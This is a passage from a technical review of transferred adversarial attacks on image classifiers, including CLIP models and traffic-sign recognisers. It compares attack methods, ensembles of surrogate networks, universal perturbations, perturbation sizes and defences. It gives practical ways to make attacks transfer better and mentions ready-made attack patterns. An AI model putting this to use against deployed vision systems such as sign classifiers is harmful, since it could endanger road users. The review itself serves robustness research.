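The ranking isn't the same on every dataset. In the same comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the target's accuracy was 42.9% under FGSM, 36.3% under iterated FGSM and 35.1% under momentum. The small steps helped there, and adding momentum lowered accuracy only slightly further. Momentum still did the most damage on both datasets, so it is the safest choice of the six.

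### Why the smallest changes transfer badly

The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks barely affected the target because they look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. In a simple form, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, h is a penalty that falls to zero once the surrogate gives a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two. When the penalty reaches zero, only the first term is left, and it rewards making the perturbation smaller. The search therefore settles just across the surrogate's class boundary. The elastic-net attack differs mainly in how it measures size, since it also adds up the absolute pixel changes.

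Like Katzir and Elovici's examples, such a perturbation fails if the target's boundary is slightly further away. Suppose that both networks have nearly straight boundaries, and that the image lies at distance d from each. Moving it a distance d straight towards the surrogate's boundary brings it only R · d closer to the target's, where R is the alignment between the two networks. To cross the target's boundary, the attacker has to move the image a distance of

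d / R

which is twice the smallest perturbation if R is 0.5, and five times if R is 0.2. FGSM and the other step methods don't have this problem, because they go on raising the loss up to the limit ε even when the surrogate already gives a wrong answer.

The results are therefore poor because the method stops early, not because it chooses a bad direction. An attacker can fix this by requiring the surrogate to be wrong by a wide margin, or by scaling up the finished perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they first measured transfer. The smallest change is still useful for measuring how close an image lies to a network's decision boundary.

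### Why attacks aimed at a chosen class mostly fail

In the same experiment, the target model assigned the chosen wrong class to only 14.7% of images under the targeted momentum attack, although it misclassified 61.6% under the untargeted version. Some of the targeted successes are due to chance, because if 60% of answers were wrong and spread evenly over CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes, any chosen class would receive about 6.7% of the images.

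An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of its correct class, and many directions do that. A targeted attack has to move the image into one chosen class, and it transfers only if both networks assign the altered image to that class. Both may stop classifying an altered cat as a cat, but one may label it a dog and the other a frog. Zheng and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the region many networks all assign to the chosen class is typically small.

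In their measurements on ImageNet, targeted attacks were much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Against 31 target classifiers, untargeted iterated FGSM fooled the target on an average of 22.2% of images at an ε of 4/255. The targeted version succeeded on only 1.8%, even at an ε of 16/255. Transforming the image region by region raised the targeted rate to 29.4%, and to 62.0% against undefended convolutional networks alone.

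A closer surrogate also helps. When Mahmood and colleagues let the attacker query the target and use all its training data, the targeted momentum attack succeeded on 22.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 54% of Fashion-MNIST images, the latter at an ε of 0.1. Targeted success matters more for traffic signs than for accuracy figures, because making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit is more useful to an attacker than making it read the sign as an arbitrary one.

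### Attacking several surrogates at once

With K surrogates, the attacker can look for one perturbation that raises the average of their losses:

(1/K) · (L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) + … + L_K(x + δ))

The attacker can also average the networks' raw outputs before computing a single loss, or take one step on each surrogate in turn. In every version, a change that fools most of the surrogates counts for much more than a change that fools only one.

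A simplified model suggests how much extra surrogates should help. Suppose that each network's gradient is the sum of a part common to all networks and a private part three times as long, and that the private parts are all at right angles to one another and to the common part. Averaging K gradients keeps the common part and shrinks the private part by a factor of √K. The alignment with an unseen target is then

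R = 1 / (√(1 + 9) · √(1 + 9/K))

which comes to 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.18 for four, 0.25 for 16 and 0.30 for 64. It can never exceed 0.32, because the target has a private part of its own. The first few surrogates therefore matter most. Real networks of similar design also share some of their peculiarities, so 16 closely related surrogates would help less than the model predicts.

### Surrogate variety and flat regions

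Zheng and colleagues combined many surrogates with a search for flat regions. An adversarial image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss fails if the target's peak is in a slightly different place. On a broad plateau, a small shift matters less. Their method, DRAP, therefore looks for an image whose loss stays high even after the worst small change r:

maximise the average over the surrogates of min over r of L_k(x_adv + r)

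This attack's loss has the opposite sign, so its plateaus are called "flat minima". At each step, the attack takes one surrogate and uses five small gradient steps to find the r that most weakens the adversarial image. It then computes the gradient at the weakened image and uses that gradient in a momentum update. The first few rounds leave out r because searching for flatness too early slows the attack.

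The surrogates came from five network designs: two ordinary convolutional networks, an ordinary transformer, and a convolutional network and a transformer that were both adversarially trained. Zheng and colleagues trained each for another 40 passes over the data, mostly at fairly high learning rates, and saved a copy after every pass. This gave 200 surrogates, and the attack used each one once. The competing methods attacked the five original networks together by averaging their outputs.

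The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs at an ε of 4/255. The table gives the average success rates of untargeted attacks on each type of target, where "defended" means adversarially trained.

| Method | Undefended convolutional | Undefended transformer | Defended convolutional | Defended transformer | All 31 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 40.4% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.9% | 22.2% |
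| Momentum | 55.1% | 23.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 53.1% | 27.1% | 16.0% | 12.4% | 30.0% |
| Blending in other classes | 64.6% | 23.1% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| Region-by-region transformation | 82.9% | 49.2% | 17.5% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| DRAP | 80.3% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

The rates for defended targets probably include many images that these networks misclassify without any attack. On one defended ResNet-50, the methods scored from 39.6% to about 51%, and the lowest score came from a method that barely affected other defended networks. The differences between methods are more informative there than the rates.

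Against undefended targets, transforming the image region by region did more damage than DRAP and required only the five original networks. DRAP's lead in the last column comes entirely from defended targets. Combining methods also helps. Momentum and random resizing averaged about 30% each when used alone, and 43.5% together.

Most of DRAP's advantage seems to come from its surrogates rather than its search for flat regions. When Zheng and colleagues removed the search but kept the 200 surrogates and the momentum, the average fell only from 46.1% to 43.6%. A momentum attack on the five original networks averaged 30.1%. The two momentum attacks also differed in the number of steps and in how they combined the networks, so the surrogates may not account for the whole 13.5-point gap. The search for flat regions helped most against undefended transformers, where it added about 6 points.

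Saving copies during further training takes little computation compared with training 200 networks from scratch. The attack itself takes about as much computation as simpler attacks. It needs 1,075 gradient computations per image, while 200 steps of iterated FGSM on five networks need 1,000.

### X-Transfer: one pattern for both datasets

Neither Mahmood and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested traffic signs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, applied the same perturbation to every image in both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

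Their targets were CLIP models, which match pictures to text. A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a sentence. To classify a CIFAR-10 image, the user encodes one sentence for each class, such as "an image of a ship", and picks the sentence whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. A CLIP model can therefore classify animals or traffic signs without training on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

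A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern δ that makes an altered picture's encoding as different as possible from the original's:

minimise the average of sim(f_k(x + δ), f_k(x)) over images x and surrogates f_k

Here f_k is the image encoder of surrogate k, and sim measures the similarity of two encodings. The attack doesn't use class labels. It draws its images from ImageNet and limits the pattern to 12/255. Starting from a random pattern, it repeats these steps for one pass through ImageNet, or roughly 1,250 rounds:

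1. Draw 1,024 photographs and add the current pattern to each.
2. Give every surrogate in the pool a score, and choose the k surrogates with the highest scores.
3. Measure how similar the altered and original encodings still are on the chosen surrogates, and update their scores.
4. Move every value of the pattern by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average similarity, and clip the pattern to 12/255.

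The score in step 2 is

Rᵢ + √(2 · ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity left on surrogate i, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen that surrogate, and n is the total number of choices. The first term favours surrogates that the pattern has not yet fooled, and the second favours those that the attack has rarely tried. For pools of 16, 32 and 64 surrogates, k was 4, 8 and 16.

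Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP models that were not in the pools. Five were OpenAI's original models, whose training images are not public. Some of the other four were closely related to surrogates. For example, the pool of 64 included a longer-trained version of one target. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that the pattern removed, averaged over the nine models.

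| Surrogates in the pool | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | STL-10 | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 72.3% | 19.2% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 86.6% | 89.3% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 88.6% | 50.4% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 87.6% | 89.4% | 57.1% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 surrogates. They account for 13.9 of the 14.9 points gained between one surrogate and 64 on CIFAR-10, and for 17.0 of the 17.1 points on GTSRB. Across all eight datasets they account for about three quarters of the gain, so larger pools still help on other datasets.

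The scoring rule contributes little. With 16 surrogates, choosing four at random in each round removed 66.9% of clean accuracy on average, compared with 69.2% under the rule. A varied pool thus accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over a single surrogate. Using just one surrogate from the pool in each round did about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of processor time instead of 8.

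Patterns computed on ordinary classifiers also transferred to CLIP. An earlier pattern, computed on three ImageNet classifiers, removed 79.3% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.5% on GTSRB, slightly more than the pattern from a single CLIP surrogate. Huang and colleagues took the earlier pattern from its developers' published files, so the two patterns may differ in size.

### Why CIFAR-10 levels off near 88%

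The figures for CIFAR-10 may have stopped rising because they had almost reached their maximum. A fixed pattern tends to push every image towards the same class. With the pattern added, one of OpenAI's models classified 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as "ship" and another 8.6% as "airplane". On GTSRB, 76.0% of predictions were the warning sign for ice. But a model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "ship" still has an accuracy of 10%, so a model that starts at 90% would lose 89% of its clean accuracy.

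A second experiment supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues also made a patch, a pattern that can replace part of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. With 64 surrogates, the patch removed 99.9% of clean accuracy on ImageNet, where a classifier that always gives the same answer is 0.1% accurate. On CIFAR-10 the patch removed only 88.6%, one percentage point more than the 87.6% removed by the ordinary pattern.

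This also gives an estimate of the clean accuracy, which Huang and colleagues don't report directly. If the patch made the models give the same answer for every image, the 10% accuracy that remained was 11.4% of their clean accuracy, so their clean accuracy was about 88%. On that estimate, the pattern from 64 surrogates lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 77 points, to 11%, and the pattern from one surrogate by about 64 points, to 24%.

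The same calculation doesn't work for GTSRB because its classes differ too much in size. The patch left 6.3% of the clean accuracy there, which could fit a clean accuracy anywhere from about 10% to over 90%, depending on which sign the models mostly predicted. The models were not trained on GTSRB, so they probably started well below the 99% of a specialised classifier. Losing 89.4% of the clean accuracy would be a drop of 45 points from 50%, or 80 points from 90%. The relative loss is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, but the drop in points could be much smaller.

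### How far the results apply to small classifiers

Kingery and Bunting's FGSM attack removed only 33% of their traffic-sign target's clean accuracy, with about twice X-Transfer's ε. The method is probably part of the reason, but the two results also differ in perturbation resolution and the kind of target.

Huang and colleagues' pattern is 224×224 pixels, the usual input size of these models, so it is added to an enlarged copy of each CIFAR-10 image. Enlarging a 32×32 image to that size turns every pixel into a block of 49 pixels, and the pattern can change each one separately. The enlarged image is blurry and has no fine detail, so it does little to mask fine detail in the pattern. To use the pattern on a classifier that takes 32×32 images, an attacker would have to shrink it, which averages each block and cancels much of the detail.

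The results for STL-10 suggest that image resolution matters a great deal. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but its images are larger, at 96×96. A pattern from one surrogate removed 19.2% of clean accuracy on STL-10 and 72.7% on CIFAR-10. With 64 surrogates, the figures were 57.1% and 87.6%. The photographs differ in other ways too, but CIFAR-10's low resolution is the most likely reason for the gap. Many GTSRB images are also small, which probably inflates the traffic-sign result.

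The targets' lack of specialised training also makes them easier to fool. A network trained on GTSRB is trained to distinguish 43 signs, while a CLIP model compares each picture with short descriptions of signs that may have been rare in its training data. The CLIP model's class boundaries therefore probably lie closer to many of the images. This makes X-Transfer good evidence about general-purpose models used as sign classifiers, but weak evidence about small networks trained for the task.

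The attack is easy to carry out against CLIP models, however. The attacker can submit a 224×224 image and download a ready-made pattern from a collection published by Huang and colleagues, so they need no training images, surrogate or queries.

### Other images, chosen answers and other kinds of change

Huang and colleagues repeated the 16-surrogate attack with MSCOCO, another collection of everyday photographs, in place of ImageNet. They conclude that the choice of images doesn't matter, because the average changed by less than four points. That holds for CIFAR-10, where the loss of clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.9%, but on GTSRB it fell from 89.3% to 82.4%, so the choice may matter more for traffic signs. A pattern computed on pictures of signs might remove more accuracy than one computed on either collection.

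Huang and colleagues also made targeted patterns, which pull every picture's encoding towards that of a sentence chosen by the attacker. These succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.0% to 98.9% of GTSRB images, far above the rates for targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers. The test was easier in one respect, because they added the attacker's sentence to the possible answers as an extra class. The pattern had to make a traffic sign match an unrelated description, rather than make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a particular speed limit sign.

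Adversarial training blocked most of the damage from the 12/255 pattern. Two CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on perturbations of up to 2/255 lost 14.2% and 3.7% of their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 33.0% and 17.9% on GTSRB. Patches still removed about 89% on CIFAR-10 and 94% to 95% on GTSRB. A patch covers part of the picture with arbitrary colours, so resistance to small changes in every pixel does little to stop it.

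## How large the perturbation is

Very small changes cause most of the accuracy loss from a good transferred attack on CIFAR-10. At an ε of 8/255, the attack lowers an undefended classifier's accuracy from about 94% to about 16%, so larger perturbations have little accuracy left to remove. Traffic-sign classifiers may withstand larger changes, but the evidence is limited, partly because the scale of ε in the main experiment is unclear.

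For a given attack, each image has a threshold, the smallest ε at which the target model misclassifies it. Accuracy under attack at size ε is roughly the share of images whose threshold is above ε. It is not exactly that share because the model sometimes classifies an image correctly again at a larger ε. If many images have similar thresholds, accuracy falls steeply around that size.

### CIFAR-10

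*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted accuracy against the perturbation size ε for eight CIFAR-10 classifiers under four transferred attacks, including FGSM and the momentum method. Most other studies test a single ε, but together they show roughly the ε at which accuracy falls.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran the momentum attack at 8/255 with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Two other convolutional networks misclassified 83.9% of the altered images on average, an accuracy of 16.1%. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, also used 8/255, with five network designs that each served as both surrogate and target. They report two sets of results for undefended targets, whose accuracy before the attack was 94.25%.

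| Method | Accuracy under attack, main test | Accuracy under attack, second test |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 19.1% | 23.6% |
| Momentum | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 11.3% | 14.1% |

The main test very probably includes the five white-box cases, in which the surrogate and the target are the same network and the attack leaves almost no accuracy. If accuracy were zero for those five of the 25 pairs and matched the second test for the other 20, the averages would be 11.1%, 18.9%, 13.2% and 11.3%, almost exactly the published figures. The second test is therefore the better measure of transfer, and its momentum result is within half a percentage point of Jiang and Chen's.

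The next table compares these results with those for larger perturbations. All are for the momentum attack except Kingery and Bunting's, which is for FGSM.

| Experiment | ε, in 255ths | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Chen | 8 | 94–95% | 16.1% | about 78 points |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 | 94.3% | 16.5% | 78 points |
| Miller and Vosoughi, fully trained surrogate | 12.75 | 92–96% | 15.6–26.6% | 68–80 points |
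| Mahmood and colleagues, no queries | 12.75 | 92.8% | 38.4% | 54 points |
| Kingery and Bunting | 76.5 | 83% | 12% | 71 points |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily down the table, because the experiments differ in more than ε. The surrogate also matters a great deal. When Jiang and Chen switched to two adversarially trained surrogates at the same 8/255, the share of misclassified images fell from 83.9% to 29.1% with one and 24.9% with the other. But the top two rows show that 8/255 is enough to remove 78 points of accuracy. Kingery and Bunting's attack removed no more with an ε almost ten times as large.

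*Season* (2026) includes a comparison in which only ε changes, probably with ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average success rate over eight targets.

| Surrogate | Momentum, 8/255 | Momentum, 16/255 | Random resizing, 8/255 | Random resizing, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 53.2% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 78.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.8% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 71.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 46.2% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 77.4% |
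| ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 65.8% | 66.0% | 79.6% |

Doubling ε raised the success rate by 14 to 17 percentage points in all eight comparisons. These attacks fooled the targets on 41% to 66% of images at 8/255, so they had more room to improve than the CIFAR-10 attacks.

The step size also affects the shape of such a curve. An attack that takes ten steps of 1/255 can't move a pixel by more than 10/255, so the curve is flat beyond that ε regardless of the target. *Season* avoids this by making each step a tenth of ε.

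### Traffic signs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tested perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.5 on GTSRB in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of their paper on query-trained surrogates. They plot the results as curves and give exact figures only for 0.3, at which the target misread about two thirds of the signs.

In the rest of the sweep, traffic-sign attacks with a perturbation size (ε) below 0.3 transferred better than attacks of the same size on MNIST digits. At 0.3 the order reversed, and the target misread 79% to 84% of the digits.

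Papernot and colleagues suggest that traffic signs are easier to attack with small changes than digits are because a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values and a digit image has only 784. They point out that an attacker using the same ε applies almost four times as much total change to a sign. This explanation works only if ε has the same meaning on both datasets, which may not be the case.

The digits had pixel values between 0 and 1, but Papernot and colleagues rescaled the signs' values by their standard deviation, possibly before adding ε. That order is simpler, because the surrogate takes the rescaled image as its input and FGSM computes the gradient with respect to that input. In that case, the change on the 0 to 1 scale is

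ε_pixel = σ · ε

where σ is the standard deviation of the original pixel values. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so an ε of 0.3 would be at most 0.15, or 38/255. With a more typical σ of 0.25, which gives the earlier estimate of 19/255, the whole sweep would run from 0.0025 to 0.125. If Papernot and colleagues divided each image by its own standard deviation, ε would also vary from sign to sign. A dim, low-contrast picture with a σ of 0.1 would change by only 0.03, or about 8/255.

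They describe the signs altered at 0.3 as hard for people to distinguish from the originals, which fits a change of 19/255 much better than one of 76.5/255. This is only a hint, and the paper doesn't settle which figure is right. If it is 19/255, their perturbation was slightly smaller per pixel than Kingery and Bunting's 0.1 but removed considerably more accuracy. The extra loss would then have to come from the networks, the label queries or the images.

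*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) used perturbation sizes close to the CIFAR-10 convention to attack three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on GTSRB. FGSM at an ε of 0.03, just under 8/255, caused only modest declines in all three. PGD at the same size lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 47.38%. These results suggest that a single FGSM step of about 8/255 is not enough to defeat an ordinary traffic-sign classifier, but a stronger method may be. Tests like this usually compute the attack on the network being tested, in which case a transferred attack would probably do less damage.

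### Why the same ε means different things

The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, so the total length of a perturbation also depends on the size of the image. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε, which gives a length of about

ε · √n

where n is the number of pixel values. The table applies this to several of the attacks, ignoring any clipping.

| Images | Pixel values | ε | Length |
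|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.7 |
| Traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues, if ε applies after rescaling | 3,072 | about 0.075 | 4.2 |
| Traffic signs, Kingery and Bunting | 6,912 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| MNIST digits, Papernot and colleagues | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Kingery and Bunting | 3,072 | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| ImageNet at 16/255 | 150,528 | 0.063 | 24.3 |

Kingery and Bunting's CIFAR-10 perturbation was therefore three times as large per pixel as their traffic-sign perturbation, but only twice as long. The table also weakens Papernot and colleagues' explanation for the difference between signs and digits. If their ε applied after rescaling, a traffic-sign perturbation was about half as long as a digit perturbation at the same ε, so the signs' greater sensitivity must have another cause. It may be the number of classes, which they also mention. With 43 classes instead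 of ten, an image probably has more class boundaries nearby.

However, a longer perturbation on one dataset doesn't necessarily do more damage than a shorter one on another. On ImageNet, Jiang and Chen's momentum attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled four targets on an average of 44% of photographs, including some the targets would have misread anyway. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 84% at 8/255. The ImageNet perturbation was about 14 times as long if the photographs had the usual 224×224 pixels, yet it succeeded about half as often, partly because the ImageNet targets differed more from their surrogate.

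In a linear approximation, FGSM raises the surrogate's loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Suppose software enlarges an image so that each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, and the network averages each block back into one value. Each copy has a quarter of the original pixel's gradient, so the sum stays the same. At the same ε, the perturbation's Euclidean length doubles, but the loss rises by the same amount as before.

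Extra pixels strengthen the attack only if the network responds to the finer detail they allow. Some networks do, including the CLIP models that Huang and colleagues attacked with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Many GTSRB pictures are originally smaller than 48×48, so part of the perturbation's extra length in Kingery and Bunting's traffic-sign attack may have had little effect.

### Random noise as a control

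Testing the target on random noise of the same size shows how much of an attack's damage comes from simply degrading the image. The accuracy drop then splits into two parts:

clean accuracy − accuracy under attack = (clean accuracy − accuracy under noise) + (accuracy under noise − accuracy under attack)

The first bracket is the accuracy loss that noise alone would cause, and the second is the extra loss from choosing the direction of the change. In Szegedy and colleagues' scaled-up MNIST attack, for example, noise accounts for 0.6 of the 40.9 points lost, and choosing the direction accounts for the other 40.3.

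Neither Kingery and Bunting nor Papernot and colleagues measured their CIFAR-10 or traffic-sign targets under noise, so their results can't be split this way. Comparing the variance of the noise with that of the image gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, random noise of size ε has (ε/0.25)² times the image's variance.

| ε | Variance of the noise, relative to the image |
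|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.4% |
| 8/255 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 144% |

At 8/255, random noise should leave most of a classifier's accuracy intact, so nearly all of a 78-point drop must come from the direction of the perturbation. At 0.3, the noise is stronger than the image, and a classifier that never trained on noisy images could fall close to chance without any attack. If noise alone took Kingery and Bunting's CIFAR-10 target from 83% to 30%, it would explain 53 of the 71 points lost, and the direction would explain only 18. If noise left the target at 70%, the split would be 13 and 58.

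If noise alone reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy to chance (10%), subtracting the noise's effect from the attack's can't isolate what the attack adds. An attack that also reduces accuracy to 10% would appear to add nothing, even if its direction was well chosen, so the experimenter has to repeat the comparison at a smaller ε.

The noise must also match the attack in length and pattern. Uniform noise, which changes each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, is about 58% as long as an FGSM perturbation with the same limit, so it understates the degradation. Changing each value by either +ε or −ε at random gives the right length but not the right pattern, because neighbouring pixels in a real perturbation often change together.

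*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a study of human vision, used a more closely matched control. It flipped the perturbation before adding it to the image, which preserves the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. This control may work less well for traffic signs, because many are nearly symmetrical and a flipped perturbation could still line up with the sign.

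Targeted attacks provide another check, because noise rarely makes a classifier choose a particular wrong class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore includes targeted attacks at 16/255 alongside its untargeted ones at 4/255, and treats targeted attacks at 4/255 as too strict a test.

The specific wrong answers a classifier gives can also indicate degradation. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind and found that, as ε grew, it labelled most digits as 4 or 8. At an ε of 0.25, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s. They suggest that the altered images may have had as much white as an 8. A classifier that answers only 4 or 8 can still be right on about a fifth of the digits. This may help explain why, in tests on another digit classifier, raising ε above 0.4 barely improved the attack, and the success rate for most surrogates levelled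 off at 72% to 80%.

### When people begin to misread the images

A limit on ε doesn't guarantee that a person can still read the altered image correctly. An attacker can darken the light parts of a picture by ε and lighten the dark parts by ε, which reduces the contrast by 2ε. At 8/255 this removes a contrast of 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is barely noticeable on a clear sign. At 0.1 it removes 0.2, enough to erase the symbol on a badly lit sign, and at 0.3 it removes 0.6, enough to erase the symbols on many ordinary signs. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. FGSM isn't designed to erase contrast, but the limit would permit it.

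*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Under these attacks, a highly robust classifier misclassified 2,629 test images. Three people then classified the same altered images, and their average score was 25% lower than on the clean versions. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the study classed 727 of the altered images as invalid. In some, the attack had hidden the original object, and in others it had added something that looked like an object of another class.

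Researchers normally run AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the perturbations were very probably that size. If the classifier was tested on the full set of 10,000 images, about 7% of them became invalid. This shows that 8/255 is enough to change the apparent content of some 32×32 images. The rate may be lower for ordinary transferred attacks of the same size, because the study selected images that had fooled a robust classifier. Such a classifier relies more on features that people also use, so an attack on it is more likely to change what a person sees. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates look more like noise.

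People tolerate much larger changes if the attack leaves most pixels unchanged. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people classified MNIST digits altered by such an attack about as well as the originals, even when the altered pixels changed by up to 0.7. That result doesn't apply to FGSM, which changes almost every pixel, or to colour photographs, which have less contrast than white digits on black.

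Traffic signs still need a study of how well people recognise them when perturbed. Papernot and colleagues remark that signs altered at ε = 0.3 are hard to distinguish, but they did not test this on people. Stallkamp and colleagues tested volunteers on clean GTSRB images, which gives a good baseline. Repeating that test at several values of ε, with random noise as a control, would show where people begin to misread the signs. Beyond that point, an attack's accuracy drop would be hard to interpret because the correct answer would no longer be clear.

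### The 8/255 convention

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* already used 8/255 as its fixed perturbation size for CIFAR-10 in 2019. According to Zheng and colleagues, who developed the DRAP attack, earlier studies of transferred attacks usually allowed 16/255. They say researchers moved to 8/255, and then sometimes to 4/255, as stronger attacks made the larger limit too easy. On this account, the choice of limit depended partly on how difficult the test was for attackers, not only on what people can see.

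Papers still usually justify the size of the perturbation by how visible it is. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) chose 8/255 for ImageNet to keep perturbations "almost imperceptible". But *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to pick out altered images, and first showed them one at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image. Both descriptions can be fair, because visibility depends on the image, its size on the screen and whether the viewer is looking for changes.

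A shared limit makes attacks comparable on the same dataset at the same resolution, but it is less useful once most attacks succeed. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues' target models had 13.9% accuracy under PGD and 14.1% under random resizing, too close to rank the two methods. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, which leaves more room for attacks to differ, and 8/255 on ImageNet.

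The ranking of methods can also depend on ε. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer methods and found that some need a larger ε to be effective, particularly those designed to change meaningful features of the image rather than just raise the loss. This fits Yu and colleagues' main test, where two attacks on the surrogate's internal features left 16.3% and 19.5% accuracy at 8/255, while PGD left 11.3%. A tester who tries only 8/255 could therefore dismiss a method that would do the most damage at 16/255.

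## How much accuracy defended classifiers keep

A well-chosen transferred attack can remove all of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy, but the best defences keep most of it. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, ran 264 attacks on several classifiers and scored each classifier on the attack that lowered its accuracy most. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.0% for an undefended network, from 85.3% to 68.8% for one with the standard defence, adversarial training, and from 96.1% to 88.6% for one with their own defence, PubDef.

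### The worst of 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads surrogates instead of training them, and who can't send the target enough queries to learn from its answers. They collected 24 public CIFAR-10 classifiers as surrogates, of which 12 were ordinary and 12 were robust in some way. They then ran 11 attack methods on each, including PGD, the momentum method and several that transform the image. (One method did not work on one surrogate, so the exact count for CIFAR-10 is 263.)

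They also tested two earlier defences, DVERGE and TRS, which combine several networks and train them to have different weaknesses.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 96.3 points |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% | 60.6 points |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% | 55.2 points |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 28.0 points |
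| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 20.2 points |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 16.5 points |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 7.5 points |

Most studies report a single attack or an average over several, which is a milder test than reporting the strongest of many. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, nine attacks from ordinary surrogates removed 71 points of accuracy on average, and the best removed 92. On defended targets, attacks from the mid-ranked defended surrogate removed 9 points on average, and the best removed 17. Choosing from 264 combinations gives the attacker an even better chance of finding a strong one, which probably helps explain why the undefended network kept no accuracy, while single attacks at 8/255 in other studies left about 16%.

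The worst case assumes that the attacker knows which combination will work best, though Sitawarin and colleagues argue that a few queries are enough to pick a good surrogate. Their measure applies one combination to the whole test set. An attacker who could submit all 264 versions of each image would lower accuracy further, because different attacks fool the target on different images.

Sitawarin and colleagues don't give a number for ε, but it was very probably 8/255. They took their adversarially trained network from RobustBench, whose limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Their ImageNet results also fit RobustBench's limit for that dataset, 4/255. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 63.0% to 36.2%, close to the white-box accuracy of 34.96% that *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists at 4/255 for what appears to be the same network.

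This match also suggests a flaw in the ImageNet comparison. The 24 ImageNet surrogates include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same developers as the target, so the worst attack on the target was probably a white-box attack, computed on the target itself. PubDef's lead of nearly 27 points over adversarial training on ImageNet is therefore probably exaggerated. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to have the same problem. PubDef's lead of about 20 points on CIFAR-10 is unaffected, because the CIFAR-10 surrogates don't include the adversarially trained target.

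### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that give a low loss even after the worst small change to each image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over every δ within ε

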